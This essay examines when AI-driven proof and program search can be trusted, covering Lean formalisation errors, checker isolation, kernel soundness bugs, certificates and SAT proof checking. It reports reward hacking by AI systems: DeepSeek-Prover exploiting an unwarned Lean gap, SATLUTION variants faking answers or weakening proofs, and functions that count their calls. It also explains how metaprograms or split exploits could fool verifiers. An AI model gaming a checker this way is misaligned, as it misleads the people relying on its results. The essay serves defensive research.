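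Definitions need as much attention as the statement that uses them, and some don't exist yet. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, a famous open problem, claims that two quantities are equal. In the thread about problem 124, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard pointed out that Lean's main library defined neither of them. Anyone stating the conjecture would have to define both first, and an error in either definition would change the meaning of the statement even though its wording stayed the same.

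Review is more worthwhile when people agree on the statement before anyone searches for a proof. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, proposed that the Lean community publish standard files for this purpose. Many people can then examine one statement, and a program can check that a submitted proof hasn't changed it. In the same discussion, Timothy Chow argued that this is feasible for well-known open problems, but that the average referee would find it very hard to confirm that the Lean version of an ordinary lemma in a new paper matches the text.

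Some recent results have used such statements. The Lean version of a proof OpenAI announced about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, used the statement already in Formal Conjectures with only technical changes, such as to notation. The statement could still be wrong, but nobody had worded it to suit the proof.

### Asking a language model

Language models can compare an English problem with its Lean version much faster than people can. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested how accurately they do this on 92 problems whose faults were already known, asking about six types of error for each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 87% of the errors, but only 30% of the errors it reported were real. GPT-5.2 caught 91%, and 24% of the errors it reported were real. Both were much better at spotting missing or extra conditions than mistranslations of the problem. Newer models may do better,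 but the researchers recommend using models only for a first screening, with people making the final decision.

A model that reviews statements is a learned verifier, so it matters whether a search can exploit its errors. If people write the statements in advance and the model only flags suspicious ones, it may miss faults, but further proof search doesn't make it miss more. The risk is greater when a system translates the problem itself. Suppose it writes a hundred Lean versions and keeps any that the reviewer approves as faithful and the prover can prove. Weakened versions are easier to prove, so a version that passes both checks is more likely to be weak than a typical version the reviewer approved. The system could avoid this selection effect by choosing one version before it tries to prove any of them, but the effect returns if it tries another translation whenever a proof fails.

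## Can search break the proof checker itself?

A proof can be accepted by mistake even if its formal statement exactly matches the intended claim. The *trusted base* is all the software and assumptions that must be correct for an acceptance to be reliable. For a Lean proof, it includes several layers besides the kernel.

### From source file to verdict

A person or model writes a proof as source code. Lean's *elaborator* translates this code into a fully detailed proof, with help from *tactics*, which are commands that work out part of a proof automatically. The kernel then checks every step. Tactics can be large and complicated without making the result less reliable, since the kernel should reject any invalid proof they build.

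| Layer | What it does | How a false proof could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Elaborator and tactics | Build the detailed proof | A bug keeps the proof from reaching the kernel |
| Axioms | State what the proof may assume | The prover adds an assumption that implies the goal |
| Compiler | Runs long calculations quickly, if the proof asks for this | The compiled program gives a wrong result |
| Kernel | Checks each step | It omits a check |
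| Runtime, arithmetic library and hardware | Run the kernel | They corrupt its memory or calculate wrongly |
| Reporting script | Decides whether the attempt succeeded | It misses a sign that the proof is incomplete |

Ordinary mathematics in Lean rests on three standard axioms, and a built-in command lists the axioms that a theorem depends on. Authors can add their own axioms, for example to use a published result that nobody has translated into Lean. Rute said on the Lean community's forum (Lean Zulip, 2025) that each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. Authors can also write "sorry" in place of a proof. Lean then prints a warning and fills the gap with an axiom called sorryAx, which can prove any statement.

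Lean files can contain *metaprograms*, programs that run while Lean reads the file. Mathematicians use them to add notation and tactics. But *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* explains that a metaprogram can also replace the code that handles the word "theorem", so that later lines no longer mean what they appear to mean. It can even write to the disk and alter Lean itself. So if the author might cheat, a file that looks right and produces no errors is weak evidence that the proof is valid.

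### A gap without a warning

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is a family of language models that DeepSeek trained to write Lean proofs, partly through reinforcement learning that rewarded proofs that Lean accepted.

Before version 4.20.0 of Lean, a tactic that searches for a theorem to apply could leave a gap in the proof without triggering the usual warning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain that the gap interacted with another inconsistency in the proof, and that the theorem never went through the kernel's ordinary check. A script that only looked for warnings would count the proof as complete. At least three of DeepSeek's claimed proofs depended on this bug, one for a problem in miniF2F and two for problems in PutnamBench, a set drawn from a North American university competition.

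The bug was in the elaborator, and the reporting scripts did not detect it. The kernel had not accepted a false proof. The model exploited the bug without being asked to look for one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. One bug is weak evidence for such a broad claim, though the results for coding agents also support it.

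### The same bug during tree search

The DeepSeek model kept this behavior after training, so researchers could measure how often a search returns the faulty proofs. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) compares two ways of using the 7-billion-parameter version. In plain sampling, the model writes complete proofs independently. The tree search first proposes proof plans in ordinary language, then writes several Lean proofs for each plan and returns more often to the plans that score well. Part of a plan's score is the share of its proofs that compile.

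The usual check accepted a proof if it compiled and a scan found no "sorry". Vamshi and Yang then listed the axioms used by every proof that passed, across all the models and benchmarks in their study, and removed any proof that depended on sorryAx. The table shows the results on PutnamBench's 659 problems.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Removed | Solved after the audit |
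|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

With plain sampling, quadrupling the number of attempts added five solved problems before the audit but only one after it. The precision ceiling described earlier applies here too. The model had already found most of the genuine proofs within its reach, and the extra attempts mainly found the exploit on harder problems.

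Tree search produced more than twice as many faulty proofs as plain sampling, but it also produced more genuine ones. At 128 attempts, the audit removed 43% of the solutions from tree search and 44% of those from plain sampling. At 32 attempts, the figures were 41% and 31%, a difference of one or two proofs. Vamshi and Yang suggest that tree search could increase the number of faulty proofs from a model that already produces them, without introducing a new exploit, but they do not attribute the higher counts to the search procedure.

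The scoring could in principle steer the search towards the exploit. A plan whose faulty proofs compile gets a higher score and therefore more attempts, much as an absurd score attracted the evolutionary search in the circle-packing experiment. The PutnamBench experiment did not test for this, and each of its figures comes from a single run.

The exploit depended heavily on the generator and the task. Two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a Kimina model, produced no accepted proofs that relied on sorryAx. The DeepSeek model tried the same pattern on one of 200 problems in a physics set, but that attempt did not compile. Vamshi and Yang think the model knows too little graduate physics in Lean to write the surrounding code that the exploit needs. If so, a better model would be more likely to get a false proof accepted on those problems.

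The experiment used Lean 4.15.0, which predates the fix. Researchers often keep an old version so that their results remain comparable and existing files still compile, but that also keeps its bugs. Either upgrading or listing the axioms would have closed the gap.

### When a proof relies on the compiler

The kernel is slow at long calculations, so Lean has an option that compiles a calculation into ordinary machine code, runs it, and accepts the result as an axiom. This adds the whole compiler to the trusted base.

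*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a fault in a function that extracts part of a text. The company found it while testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6. The function should return nothing when asked for a piece at an astronomically distant position, and by its logical definition it does, but the compiled version returned the entire text.

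A proof could use the definition to show that the piece was empty and the compiled code to show that it was not. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, so the company "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that two positive cubes never add up to another cube, and that the same is true for all higher powers. The theorem's real proof took centuries to find, and Anthropic's translation of it into Lean has 13 million lines.

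The kernel worked correctly here too. It accepted the compiler's result because the proof had added an axiom that allowed it to, and that axiom appears in the theorem's list of axioms. The fake proof would therefore fool someone who relied on Lean's editor, which showed it as checked, but not someone who allowed only the three standard axioms.

### How evaluators check untrusted proofs

Epoch AI's recent benchmarks of open problems take the strict approach. In *OEIS Open*, models try to prove or disprove 492 conjectures about integer sequences. The models can run any command in their own copy of Lean, so they could tamper with Lean, its library or the file that states the problem. The evaluation therefore takes only the proof's source text from that environment.

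A second, isolated environment with a clean copy of Lean compiles the text. Compiling has to be separate from scoring because a metaprogram in the proof could otherwise interfere with the verdict. The compiled proof then goes to a third environment, where a program called SafeVerify checks it against a trusted copy of the problem. The theorem's statement and all the definitions it uses must match that copy exactly. The proof may use only the three standard axioms, which rules out gaps, extra assumptions and results from the compiler. Finally, SafeVerify runs every part of the submission through a fresh copy of the kernel, in case a metaprogram or a faulty tactic bypassed the kernel during compilation.

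The ban on compiled calculations makes long computations harder but not impossible. One accepted disproof uses a large finite calculation to establish a counterexample at n = 550,172.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a similar procedure for the 68 open Erdős problems. It uses Comparator, the checker that Lean's developers recommend for proofs that may be dishonest. Comparator compiles the submission in a sandbox that restricts which files the submission can change. It then computes the verdict outside the sandbox from a plain data file that describes the proof, so it never has to load code the submitter compiled.

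Adamczewski also used Comparator to recheck all of Claude Opus 4.8's submissions to *OEIS Open*. Comparator rejected solutions that SafeVerify had accepted for five conjectures, whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of resources. The total fell from 147 to 144. The two programs' results are close, but both programs rely on Lean's kernel, so a bug in the kernel could fool both.

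Comparator would probably have caught the DeepSeek bug, because a theorem that never went through the kernel should fail when Comparator sends it there. The axiom list also exposed the same pattern in Vamshi and Yang's audit. Adamczewski and Bloom say that Comparator defeats faulty tactics by rechecking the whole submission from the beginning, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues list the DeepSeek bug as an example of a problem that Comparator does not address.

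By their own account, both benchmarks still depend on the kernel, the checking program and the isolation of the environments. GPT-6 Astra solved five of the Erdős problems, counting extra attempts outside the standard test, and Bloom added another kind of check by writing an informal explanation of each solution. A proof that worked only because of a kernel bug would have no mathematical argument to explain. This is slow work, and Adamczewski and Bloom say that mathematicians have not yet properly digested the proofs.

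### Looking for bugs in the kernel

With the strict checks in place, the kernel is the most important target. People test a kernel by trying to make it accept a proof of *False*, a statement that has no valid proof. If the kernel accepts one, it will also accept a proof of any other statement.

In March 2026, Stérin gave Claude Opus 4.6 hints from experts and had it search for proofs of False in several checkers. It found seven in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. It found none in Lean's official kernel, but some in *independent kernels*, which are separate programs that check Lean proofs.

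The result for Lean's official kernel did not last. In July and August, newer models helped people find several bugs in the kernel, five of which are shown in the table. Nanoda and lean4lean are independent kernels.

| Fault | Fixed in | Found by | What still caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel omitted a check on one kind of definition | 4.32.1 (22 July) | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator |
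| Kernel dropped part of a definition before checking it | 4.32.2 (28 July) | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | The current version of nanoda |
| Kernel's answers depended on earlier questions | 4.33.1 (21 August) | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | Nanoda |
| Kernel failed to reject a malformed expression | 4.33.1 | Selsam, with internal models | Probably lean4lean; nanoda accepted it |
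| A counter in Lean's runtime overflowed | 4.33.1 | Selsam, with internal models | Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime |

Hulin's bug was the least worrying. According to Lean's release notes (2026), exploiting it required a malicious metaprogram in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already fake a proof there in cruder ways.

Kumar's bug was much more serious. On 25 July he published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof contained no gaps and passed the official kernel. It could also pass Comparator, according to Lean (2026).

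The bug was in how the kernel handled *inductive types*, which people define by listing the ways to build their members. For example, a list is either empty or an item followed by another list. When one such definition is nested in another, the kernel generates a simplified version to work with. The kernel dropped unused parameters from this version before checking them, so an invalid expression in one could go undetected.

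The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained in a postmortem excerpted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that nanoda checked the parameter but not a name in another kind of expression, so the old version accepted the invalid expression in the proof. Another developer had found nanoda's bug independently, and the fix was a week old when the Lean bug was reported. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, although he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that both bugs were found when they were because models had become strong enough to find such bugs.

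Selsam's three bugs were in different places. The kernel stored which expressions it had found equal, and if A equalled B and B equalled C, it concluded that A equalled C. Because the kernel's equality test sometimes fails to recognise equal expressions, this meant its answer could depend on what it had compared before. An OpenAI agent used this to construct two different proofs of False. The malformed-expression bug let a proof extract data where Lean's rules forbid it. The runtime bug was in how Lean counts the parts of a program that use each object. A crafted proof could push the count past its maximum, and on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, this corrupted the kernel's memory enough to allow a proof of False.

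Lean 4.33.1 also requires a newer version of the library that handles very large numbers, because older versions could produce wrong results in rare cases (Lean, 2026). The kernel can't detect such an error, since it uses the library for its own arithmetic.

There were more soundness bugs than these five. Lean (2026) lists five definite soundness bugs fixed in version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, including Hulin's and Kumar's. Two of the bugs fixed in that version affected people who used Comparator. The notes for version 4.34.0, released on 14 September, describe further defensive checks, such as having the kernel verify definitions that it generates itself and previously accepted without checking (Lean, 2026).

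### Deliberate attacks and accidental exploits

As far as is publicly known, people found these kernel bugs by looking for them. Lean's release notes attribute Selsam's three to "AI adversarial testing". Kumar used the Collatz disproof in launching his company, which uses Candle, a proof checker he helped develop and verify. The evidence therefore shows that models can help attackers break a kernel, but not that an ordinary proof search has broken one by accident.

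A search also seems less likely to find an exploit by accident in the kernel than in the layers around it. The elaborator would reject Kumar's malformed definition in normal source code, and the definition reached the kernel only because a metaprogram sent it there directly. According to the Lean project, all three of Selsam's bugs also needed deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly for proofs from untrusted sources. A search that proposes only ordinary proofs would be unlikely to find any of these bugs. The DeepSeek exploit, by contrast, needed only an ordinary tactic and an unlucky combination of circumstances, and it appeared repeatedly.

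A search could protect against this by forbidding metaprograms in its candidates, just as systems that evolve programs sometimes limit which parts of a file a candidate may edit. It would have to inspect the result as well as the source text, because a metaprogram can disguise what the text means.

The distinction between deliberate and accidental exploits may also be less clear than it looks. A model trained with rewards for accepted proofs might discover a kernel bug without being told to look for one. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* raises the possibility that OpenAI found some of its bugs this way. Its only evidence is that OpenAI has not made clear how it found them all, and Lean's description of adversarial testing suggests that the search was deliberate.

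### Would several kernels be enough?

De Moura's answer to these bugs is to have several independent kernels and repair faults quickly. A June 2026 Lean presentation listed the official kernel in C++, nanoda and nanobruijn in Rust, and lean4lean in Lean itself. Anyone can submit another kernel to a public testing site. Disagreement between kernels can reveal bugs that would go unnoticed with only one.

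The Collatz case supports this argument in part. Fooling both checkers required two unrelated bugs, and an up-to-date nanoda would have caught the false proof. The repair was also quick. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. After Trail of Bits reported its compiler bug, a developer proposed a partial fix in about 90 minutes, though the mismatch behind the fake proof took five days to repair.

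Independent kernels work especially well against accidental exploits. Suppose one in a million of a generator's candidates exploits a bug in one kernel, and one in a million exploits an unrelated bug in another. If these events are independent, only one candidate in a trillion exploits both bugs, so even a very wide search would rarely find one.

A deliberate attacker gets around this calculation by putting both exploits in the same proof. The Lean project acknowledges that the nature of Kumar's bug made this possible. A search that received a separate verdict from each kernel could also find the two exploits one at a time, keeping the first while it looked for the second. A search that treats a disagreement between the kernels as an ordinary rejection and tries again would hide evidence that a kernel is faulty.

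The kernels are also not fully independent. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel in the Collatz case, because its developers had copied that part of the design. Nanoda accepted the false proof that exploited one of Selsam's bugs. Programs that implement the same complicated rules can share a mistake even when different people write them in different languages.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz disproof, notes that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. People may have found Lean's recent bugs partly because it now gets so much attention.

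Quick repairs to a proof checker help people who check a proof later, but a search that has already stopped at a false proof does not resume by itself. The search would have to save its proofs and recheck them after each update to the checker. Rechecking takes little compute compared with finding the proofs, and being able to do it is an advantage over tests whose faults leave no lasting record.

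### A bet on expert scrutiny

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between its authors, Max and Thomas, on whether experts would notice a false proof quickly. Max wins if, within a year of the post, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator and turns out to be flawed after surviving at least 48 hours of scrutiny. At least two experienced Lean programmers must have spent time examining and discussing it on the Lean Zulip forum. The loser gives the money to the winner's chosen charity.

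Max, who has worked with formal methods for about eight years, expects this to happen because companies have strong financial reasons to train models on proofs, and reinforcement learning often produces models that cheat. He also argues from his experience in computer security that nobody can anticipate every attack. Rowhammer, for example, changes data by exploiting the physics of memory chips, and he can imagine an innocent-looking tactic corrupting the kernel in a similarly indirect way.

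Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, also expects more kernel bugs and more cheating by models, but he thinks people will detect the results. Lean lets users inspect a proof in many ways besides checking it with the kernel. For example, writing Kumar's malformed definition back out as normal source code immediately produces an error, and a program could do the same with every definition in a suspicious proof. Thomas also argues that a metaprogram needs certain recognisable commands to do anything subversive, and that these are fairly easy to find.

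His main worry is the amount of code models can write. A short exploit is easy to find in a short file, but a model can write a hundred million lines and could spread an exploit across many places that each look reasonable. The Collatz disproof did not test this, because reviewers, including Claude, could see that it relied on an exploit.

The bet tests more than kernel soundness. Max would also win if the proof were valid but its formal statement were subtly wrong, which the last section suggests is a common fault. The bet also concerns proofs that attract expert attention, whereas experts may read none of the thousands of proofs that a search produces to train another model or solve minor problems. Thomas could therefore win even if false proofs went unnoticed elsewhere.

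### If the theory itself is wrong

If the kernel and everything beneath it work perfectly, an accepted proof shows that the statement follows from Lean's rules and axioms. Concluding that the statement is true also requires those rules and axioms to be sound, meaning that they never lead to a false conclusion.

De Moura stresses that the Collatz bug was in the program, not in the theory it implements. But Thomas points out that nobody has written down Lean's complete theory mathematically, so some of its rules are in effect whatever the kernel accepts, with no separate standard to judge the kernel by. Mario Carneiro and others are trying to prove that lean4lean follows a precisely stated theory. Nested inductive types, the source of Kumar's bug, are among the last parts they have left to cover.

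Finishing that proof would show that the kernel implements its rules correctly, but not that the rules are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic and has axioms a program can list cannot prove its own consistency. A proof that Lean's theory is consistent must therefore assume something Lean can't prove, and people have to decide whether to believe that assumption.

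Even a consistent theory can prove false statements. One example is the theory made up of the usual axioms of arithmetic plus an axiom that they are inconsistent. If the usual axioms are consistent, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that the enlarged theory is too. Yet it proves that some number encodes a proof of a contradiction from the usual axioms, and no such number exists. A flawless kernel for this theory would accept that proof, but a search for the number would never end.

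## Which tasks admit sound verification?

Lean's kernel is among the strictest verifiers in use, yet it has accepted false proofs, and a valid proof can still establish the wrong statement. Other tasks are much easier to check, such as confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633, which requires no proof assistant. A verifier is sound for a task if it meets four conditions, and each kind of failure described so far breaks at least one of them.

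| Condition | A failure that breaks it |
|---|---|
| The thing checked is the thing wanted | A sorting test asks only whether the output is in order, so an empty list passes |
| The check settles every case it claims to settle | Tests for three years accept a leap-year function that is wrong about 1900 |
| The checker is small enough to trust | A bug in Lean's kernel lets through a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture |
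| The candidate cannot alter the checker | A graphics program changes the clock that times it |

Some failures fit more than one row. The three leap-year tests leave most cases unsettled if someone uses them to check the whole function. They fully check the narrower claim that the function is right for those three years, but the function needs to work for every year. A language-model judge usually fails on trust, because nobody can confirm that its verdicts will be right by inspecting its billions of parameters.

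Candidates are least able to alter the checker when they are plain data. For example, a verifier that receives two whole numbers and multiplies them never runs code that the generator wrote.

### Answers that are easy to check

A *certificate* is information that makes an answer easy to check. A factorisation is its own certificate. Today's computers can't factor some thousand-digit numbers, but given the factors, they can multiply them in a fraction of a second without rounding.

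The verifier still has to check the right conditions. If a factoring verifier only compares the product with the target, it accepts 1 × 8,633, which a search would find almost immediately. Requiring both factors to be greater than 1 rules this out. If someone wants prime factors, the verifier must also test whether each factor is prime, since 2 × 4 is a correct factorisation of 8.

Other certificates show that no better answer exists. Checking that 6 divides both 84 and 30 doesn't prove that 6 is their greatest common divisor, because 2 and 3 divide both too. The equation 6 = 3 × 30 − 84 certifies that no common divisor is larger, because any number that divides both 30 and 84 must also divide 6. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme et al., 2013) uses this kind of certificate to explain *certifying algorithms*, which return a certificate with every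 answer. The user then only has to trust the checker, however complicated the algorithm is.

Even a very small checker can be wrong. One algorithm in LEDA, a widely used software library, finds the largest *matching* in a network, meaning the largest set of links in which no two share an endpoint. The algorithm's description and code fill 15 pages, while its checker fits on one. The researcher Kurt Mehlhorn used to say that people could assume such simple checkers were correct. When he and his colleagues tried to prove it, they found that the checker never tested whether the links in the matching belonged to the network. If the links showed which workers could do which jobs, the checker could have accepted a plan that gave people jobs they couldn't do.

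### Checking a faster way to multiply matrices

The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications, but Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Such a scheme multiplies sums of entries from the first matrix by sums of entries from the second, then adds and subtracts the products to get the entries of the answer.

The top-right entry of the answer should be a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Strassen's scheme gets it by adding two of its seven products:

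a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂

The two middle terms cancel and leave the right entry. This works whatever numbers the letters stand for.

A program can check any scheme in the same way. For each entry of the answer, it works out how many times each possible product of an a and a b appears, and compares this with the correct number. This takes 64 comparisons for 2 × 2 matrices and 4,096 for 4 × 4 matrices. If every number matches, the scheme is correct for all pairs of matrices, whereas testing it on random matrices would only suggest that it is.

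Applying Strassen's scheme twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve found a scheme that uses 48 for complex matrices. Applying the new scheme recursively to larger N × N matrices reduces the number of multiplications from about N^2.807 to N^2.792.

An exact check of the identity doesn't show that the algorithm works in every number system or runs faster on a real computer. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version with 48 multiplications that works in any number system where division by 2 is possible. That excludes arithmetic modulo 2, which computers often use. The version also needs 204 other operations, such as additions, which take time too.

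The coefficients must also be exact, because an identity that holds only approximately brings back the tolerance errors described earlier. A search can still use approximate numbers if a separate step then makes the result exact. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a search for a better limit on how fast the number of operations must grow for very large matrices. The researchers rounded the search's solution to fractions and replaced each logarithm with a fraction rounded in the safe direction, so they could check every condition exactly.

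### When the answer is "no"

A *satisfiability solver* takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and looks for values that make the whole formula true. If it finds some, anyone can check them by substituting them into the formula. An answer that no such values exist is harder to check because it covers every combination of values, and 100 variables have about 10³⁰ combinations.

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, illustrates how a solver can prove a "no" with four conditions on two variables, x and y:

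1. x is true or y is true.
2. x is true or y is false.
3. x is false or y is true.
4. x is false or y is false.

If x is false, condition 1 requires y to be true and condition 2 requires y to be false, so x must be true. But then condition 3 requires y to be true and condition 4 requires y to be false, so no values satisfy all four conditions.

A solver can write out the steps of its proof and list the conditions each one uses. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced a proof format called LRAT that includes these lists, so the checker doesn't have to search for them. This makes the checker simple enough for people to prove it correct.

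Unverified checkers are less reliable. Philipp had AI agents build verified checkers. Comparisons with these checkers, along with other tests, revealed faults in three existing proof checkers. One of them, drat-trim, reads numbers with a leading zero as octal (base 8), so it takes 010 to mean 8. Given a formula requiring variable 8 to be true and variable "010" to be false, it finds a contradiction where there is none and accepts a false proof.

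A solver can also produce a valid proof for the wrong problem. Sundance, a new solver for checking programs, ignores commands that withdraw earlier assumptions. If the only contradiction involves a withdrawn assumption, Sundance still reports a contradiction and supplies a valid proof. The checker therefore has to read the original problem instead of relying on the solver's version of it.

People face a similar problem when they translate a question into a formula. *Happy Ending* (2024) uses a solver to show that any 30 points with no three in a line include six that form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. A verified checker confirmed the solver's proofs. The researchers separately checked the shortcuts in the formula and confirmed that their cases covered every possibility.

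Certificates also make it safer to search for better solvers. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a whole solver's code. The system tests each new version on formulas with known answers, substituting the solver's values into the formula for every "yes" and checking its proof for every "no". In early trials without written rules for the models, some versions guessed that a formula had a solution or weakened the proofs, and 7 of 20 cycles failed.

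In the main run, no version that passed the checks gave a wrong answer on the formulas from a 2025 solver competition. The best version solved 347 of them, compared with 334 for the competition's winning solver on the same machines. The solver could still be wrong about a new formula, but a user who checks the certificate each time would catch the error, so the solver doesn't have to be correct.

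### Trying every case

If a task has few enough possible inputs, a program can test them all. Suppose people need a leap-year function only for the years 1 to 9999. The verifier runs the function on each year and compares the result with the leap-year rule. A function that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4 fails on 75 years, and one that returns true only for 2000 and 2024 fails on 2,422.

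Special-casing is no longer a fault here. A function that stores all 2,424 leap years in the range passes and is correct for every year in that range. It may be wrong about the year 10000, but that year is outside the range the verifier checks.

The check is sound only if the function's answer depends only on the year. A function that counts its calls, like some of GPT-5's exploits, could be right during the check and wrong afterwards. The verifier can prevent this by running the function in a restricted language that has no memory between calls and no access to files or the clock. It also needs a time limit, since a function might run forever.

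Exhaustive checking soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. At 100 million tests a second, a program could try all 32-bit numbers, about 4.3 billion of them, in 43 seconds, but trying every pair of 32-bit numbers would take more than 5,800 years.

### Matching a trusted program

A proof can cover inputs that are too numerous to test. If people already have a correct but slow program, they can search for a faster one and require a proof that the two always give the same output.

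The usual leap-year rule tests whether a year is divisible by 4, 100 and 400. Suppose a search proposes replacing 100 with 25 and 400 with 16, so that a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4 and is either not divisible by 25 or divisible by 16. The two rules agree for every year, because a number divisible by 4 is divisible by 100 exactly when it is divisible by 25, and a number divisible by both 4 and 25 is divisible by 400 exactly when it is divisible by 16.

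For programs that work on numbers of a fixed size, a satisfiability solver can often prove that two programs always agree. A tool first builds a formula that can be satisfied only if some input makes the programs disagree. The formula has one variable for each bit of the input, so a pair of 32-bit numbers takes 64, plus others for the intermediate steps. If the solver produces a valid proof that the formula can't be satisfied, and the translation into a formula is correct, the programs agree on every input. Philipp's system includes a proof that the translation is correct for one widely used format. Some formulas, especially those involving multiplication, may still take too long to solve.

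A program proved equivalent to a reference program shares its mistakes as well as its correct answers. If the reference treats 1900 as a leap year, as Excel does, every candidate that passes will too. The proof also covers only what the programs return, so it doesn't show that the new program is faster or uses less memory.

### Finite objects and general theorems

Many problems in *combinatorics*, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, have solutions that a program can check completely. One is the *cap set* problem, where the goal is to find as many lists as possible of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, without any three lists adding up to all zeros. The lists are added digit by digit, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 3.

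*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs. FunSearch found a set of 512 lists of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to zero modulo 3 in every position. It is larger than any previously known set of this kind. Any two lists determine the third that would make the total zero, so a program can verify the set by checking that it contains none of about 131,000 such lists, using only whole numbers. This shows that a set of this size exists, but not that 512 is the maximum.

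FunSearch also limited the language model to writing the function that decided which lists to try first. A fixed program added lists one at a time and skipped any that would break the rule, so a nonsensical function could produce a small set but not an invalid one.

The same system also searched for rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. It scored these rules on sample sets of items. The scores are accurate for those samples, but a rule that scored well could still do badly on other items.

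A finite check can establish a claim about infinitely many cases if a separate proof connects the two. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, used AlphaEvolve this way to study how hard some problems are to solve even approximately. In one of these, MAX-4-CUT, the goal is to divide the points of a network into four groups so that as many links as possible run between different groups. They showed that, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can always achieve more than about 98.7% of the maximum. The previous limit was 98.83%.

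Such proofs rely on *gadgets*, small structures that translate one piece of a problem already known to be hard into a piece of the new problem. A classic example starts with the condition that at least one of x, y and z is true. The gadget replaces it with ten simpler conditions and adds a helper variable, w:

- x is true; y is true; z is true; w is true.
- x and y are not both true; y and z are not both true; x and z are not both true.
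- x is true or w is false; y is true or w is false; z is true or w is false.

If the original condition holds, some choice of w satisfies seven of the ten. If x, y and z are all false, no choice satisfies more than six. There are only 16 combinations of values, so a program can check them all. A general proof then shows that replacing every condition in a problem of any size with a copy of the gadget preserves the difference between seven and six.

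The new MAX-4-CUT gadget has 19 variables with four possible values each, so there are about 275 billion combinations. Checking them all for every candidate would have been far too slow, so Nagda and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write a faster verifier. They say the biggest challenge was preventing it from producing one that was fast but incorrect. They tested each version on artificial networks and had a language model review its code. Neither safeguard was strict enough alone, but when people inspected the results, the two together seemed to be enough.

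The final verifier took roughly a second per gadget, about 10,000 times faster than the slow one, but nobody proved that the two always agreed. For larger networks, where the slow verifier couldn't supply correct answers for the tests, the team used earlier fast verifiers, so an error in one could have passed to the next.

The theorems don't depend on the fast verifier being correct, because the researchers checked the final gadgets with the original brute-force program, which tries every combination. At the reported speeds, that would take about three hours for the largest gadget, which is practical once but not thousands of times. A fault in the fast verifier could have made the search discard a good gadget or pursue a bad one, but the final check would have rejected a false result.

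The general proof that connects the gadget to the theorem still has to be right, and people wrote and checked it by hand. Nagda et al. thank a colleague for finding an error in an earlier version of a different appendix, which derives limits by mathematical analysis rather than from AlphaEvolve's structures.

A search can fail even when its check is sound. The team also used AlphaEvolve to look for a *Hadamard matrix* with 668 rows, a grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. A computer can check one almost instantly, but AlphaEvolve didn't find any, and it couldn't reproduce a known one with 428 rows.

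### What these methods can't check

Testing alone can't settle how a program behaves on an unlimited set of inputs, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong on an untested input. A verifier could read the code instead, but Rice's theorem limits what it can conclude. For any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

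No verifier can decide, for every program, whether it correctly identifies every leap year. Suppose one could. Take any program P and write a new one that first runs P and then applies the leap-year rule. The new program is correct if P finishes, and otherwise it never returns an answer. The verifier could therefore decide whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do.

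The theorem rules out a verifier that judges every program correctly, but a verifier can still be sound if it is allowed to reject some correct programs. It can reject any program that takes too long, require a proof with each candidate, or accept only programs written in a simple language. Each option excludes some correct programs, but a search can often succeed without them.

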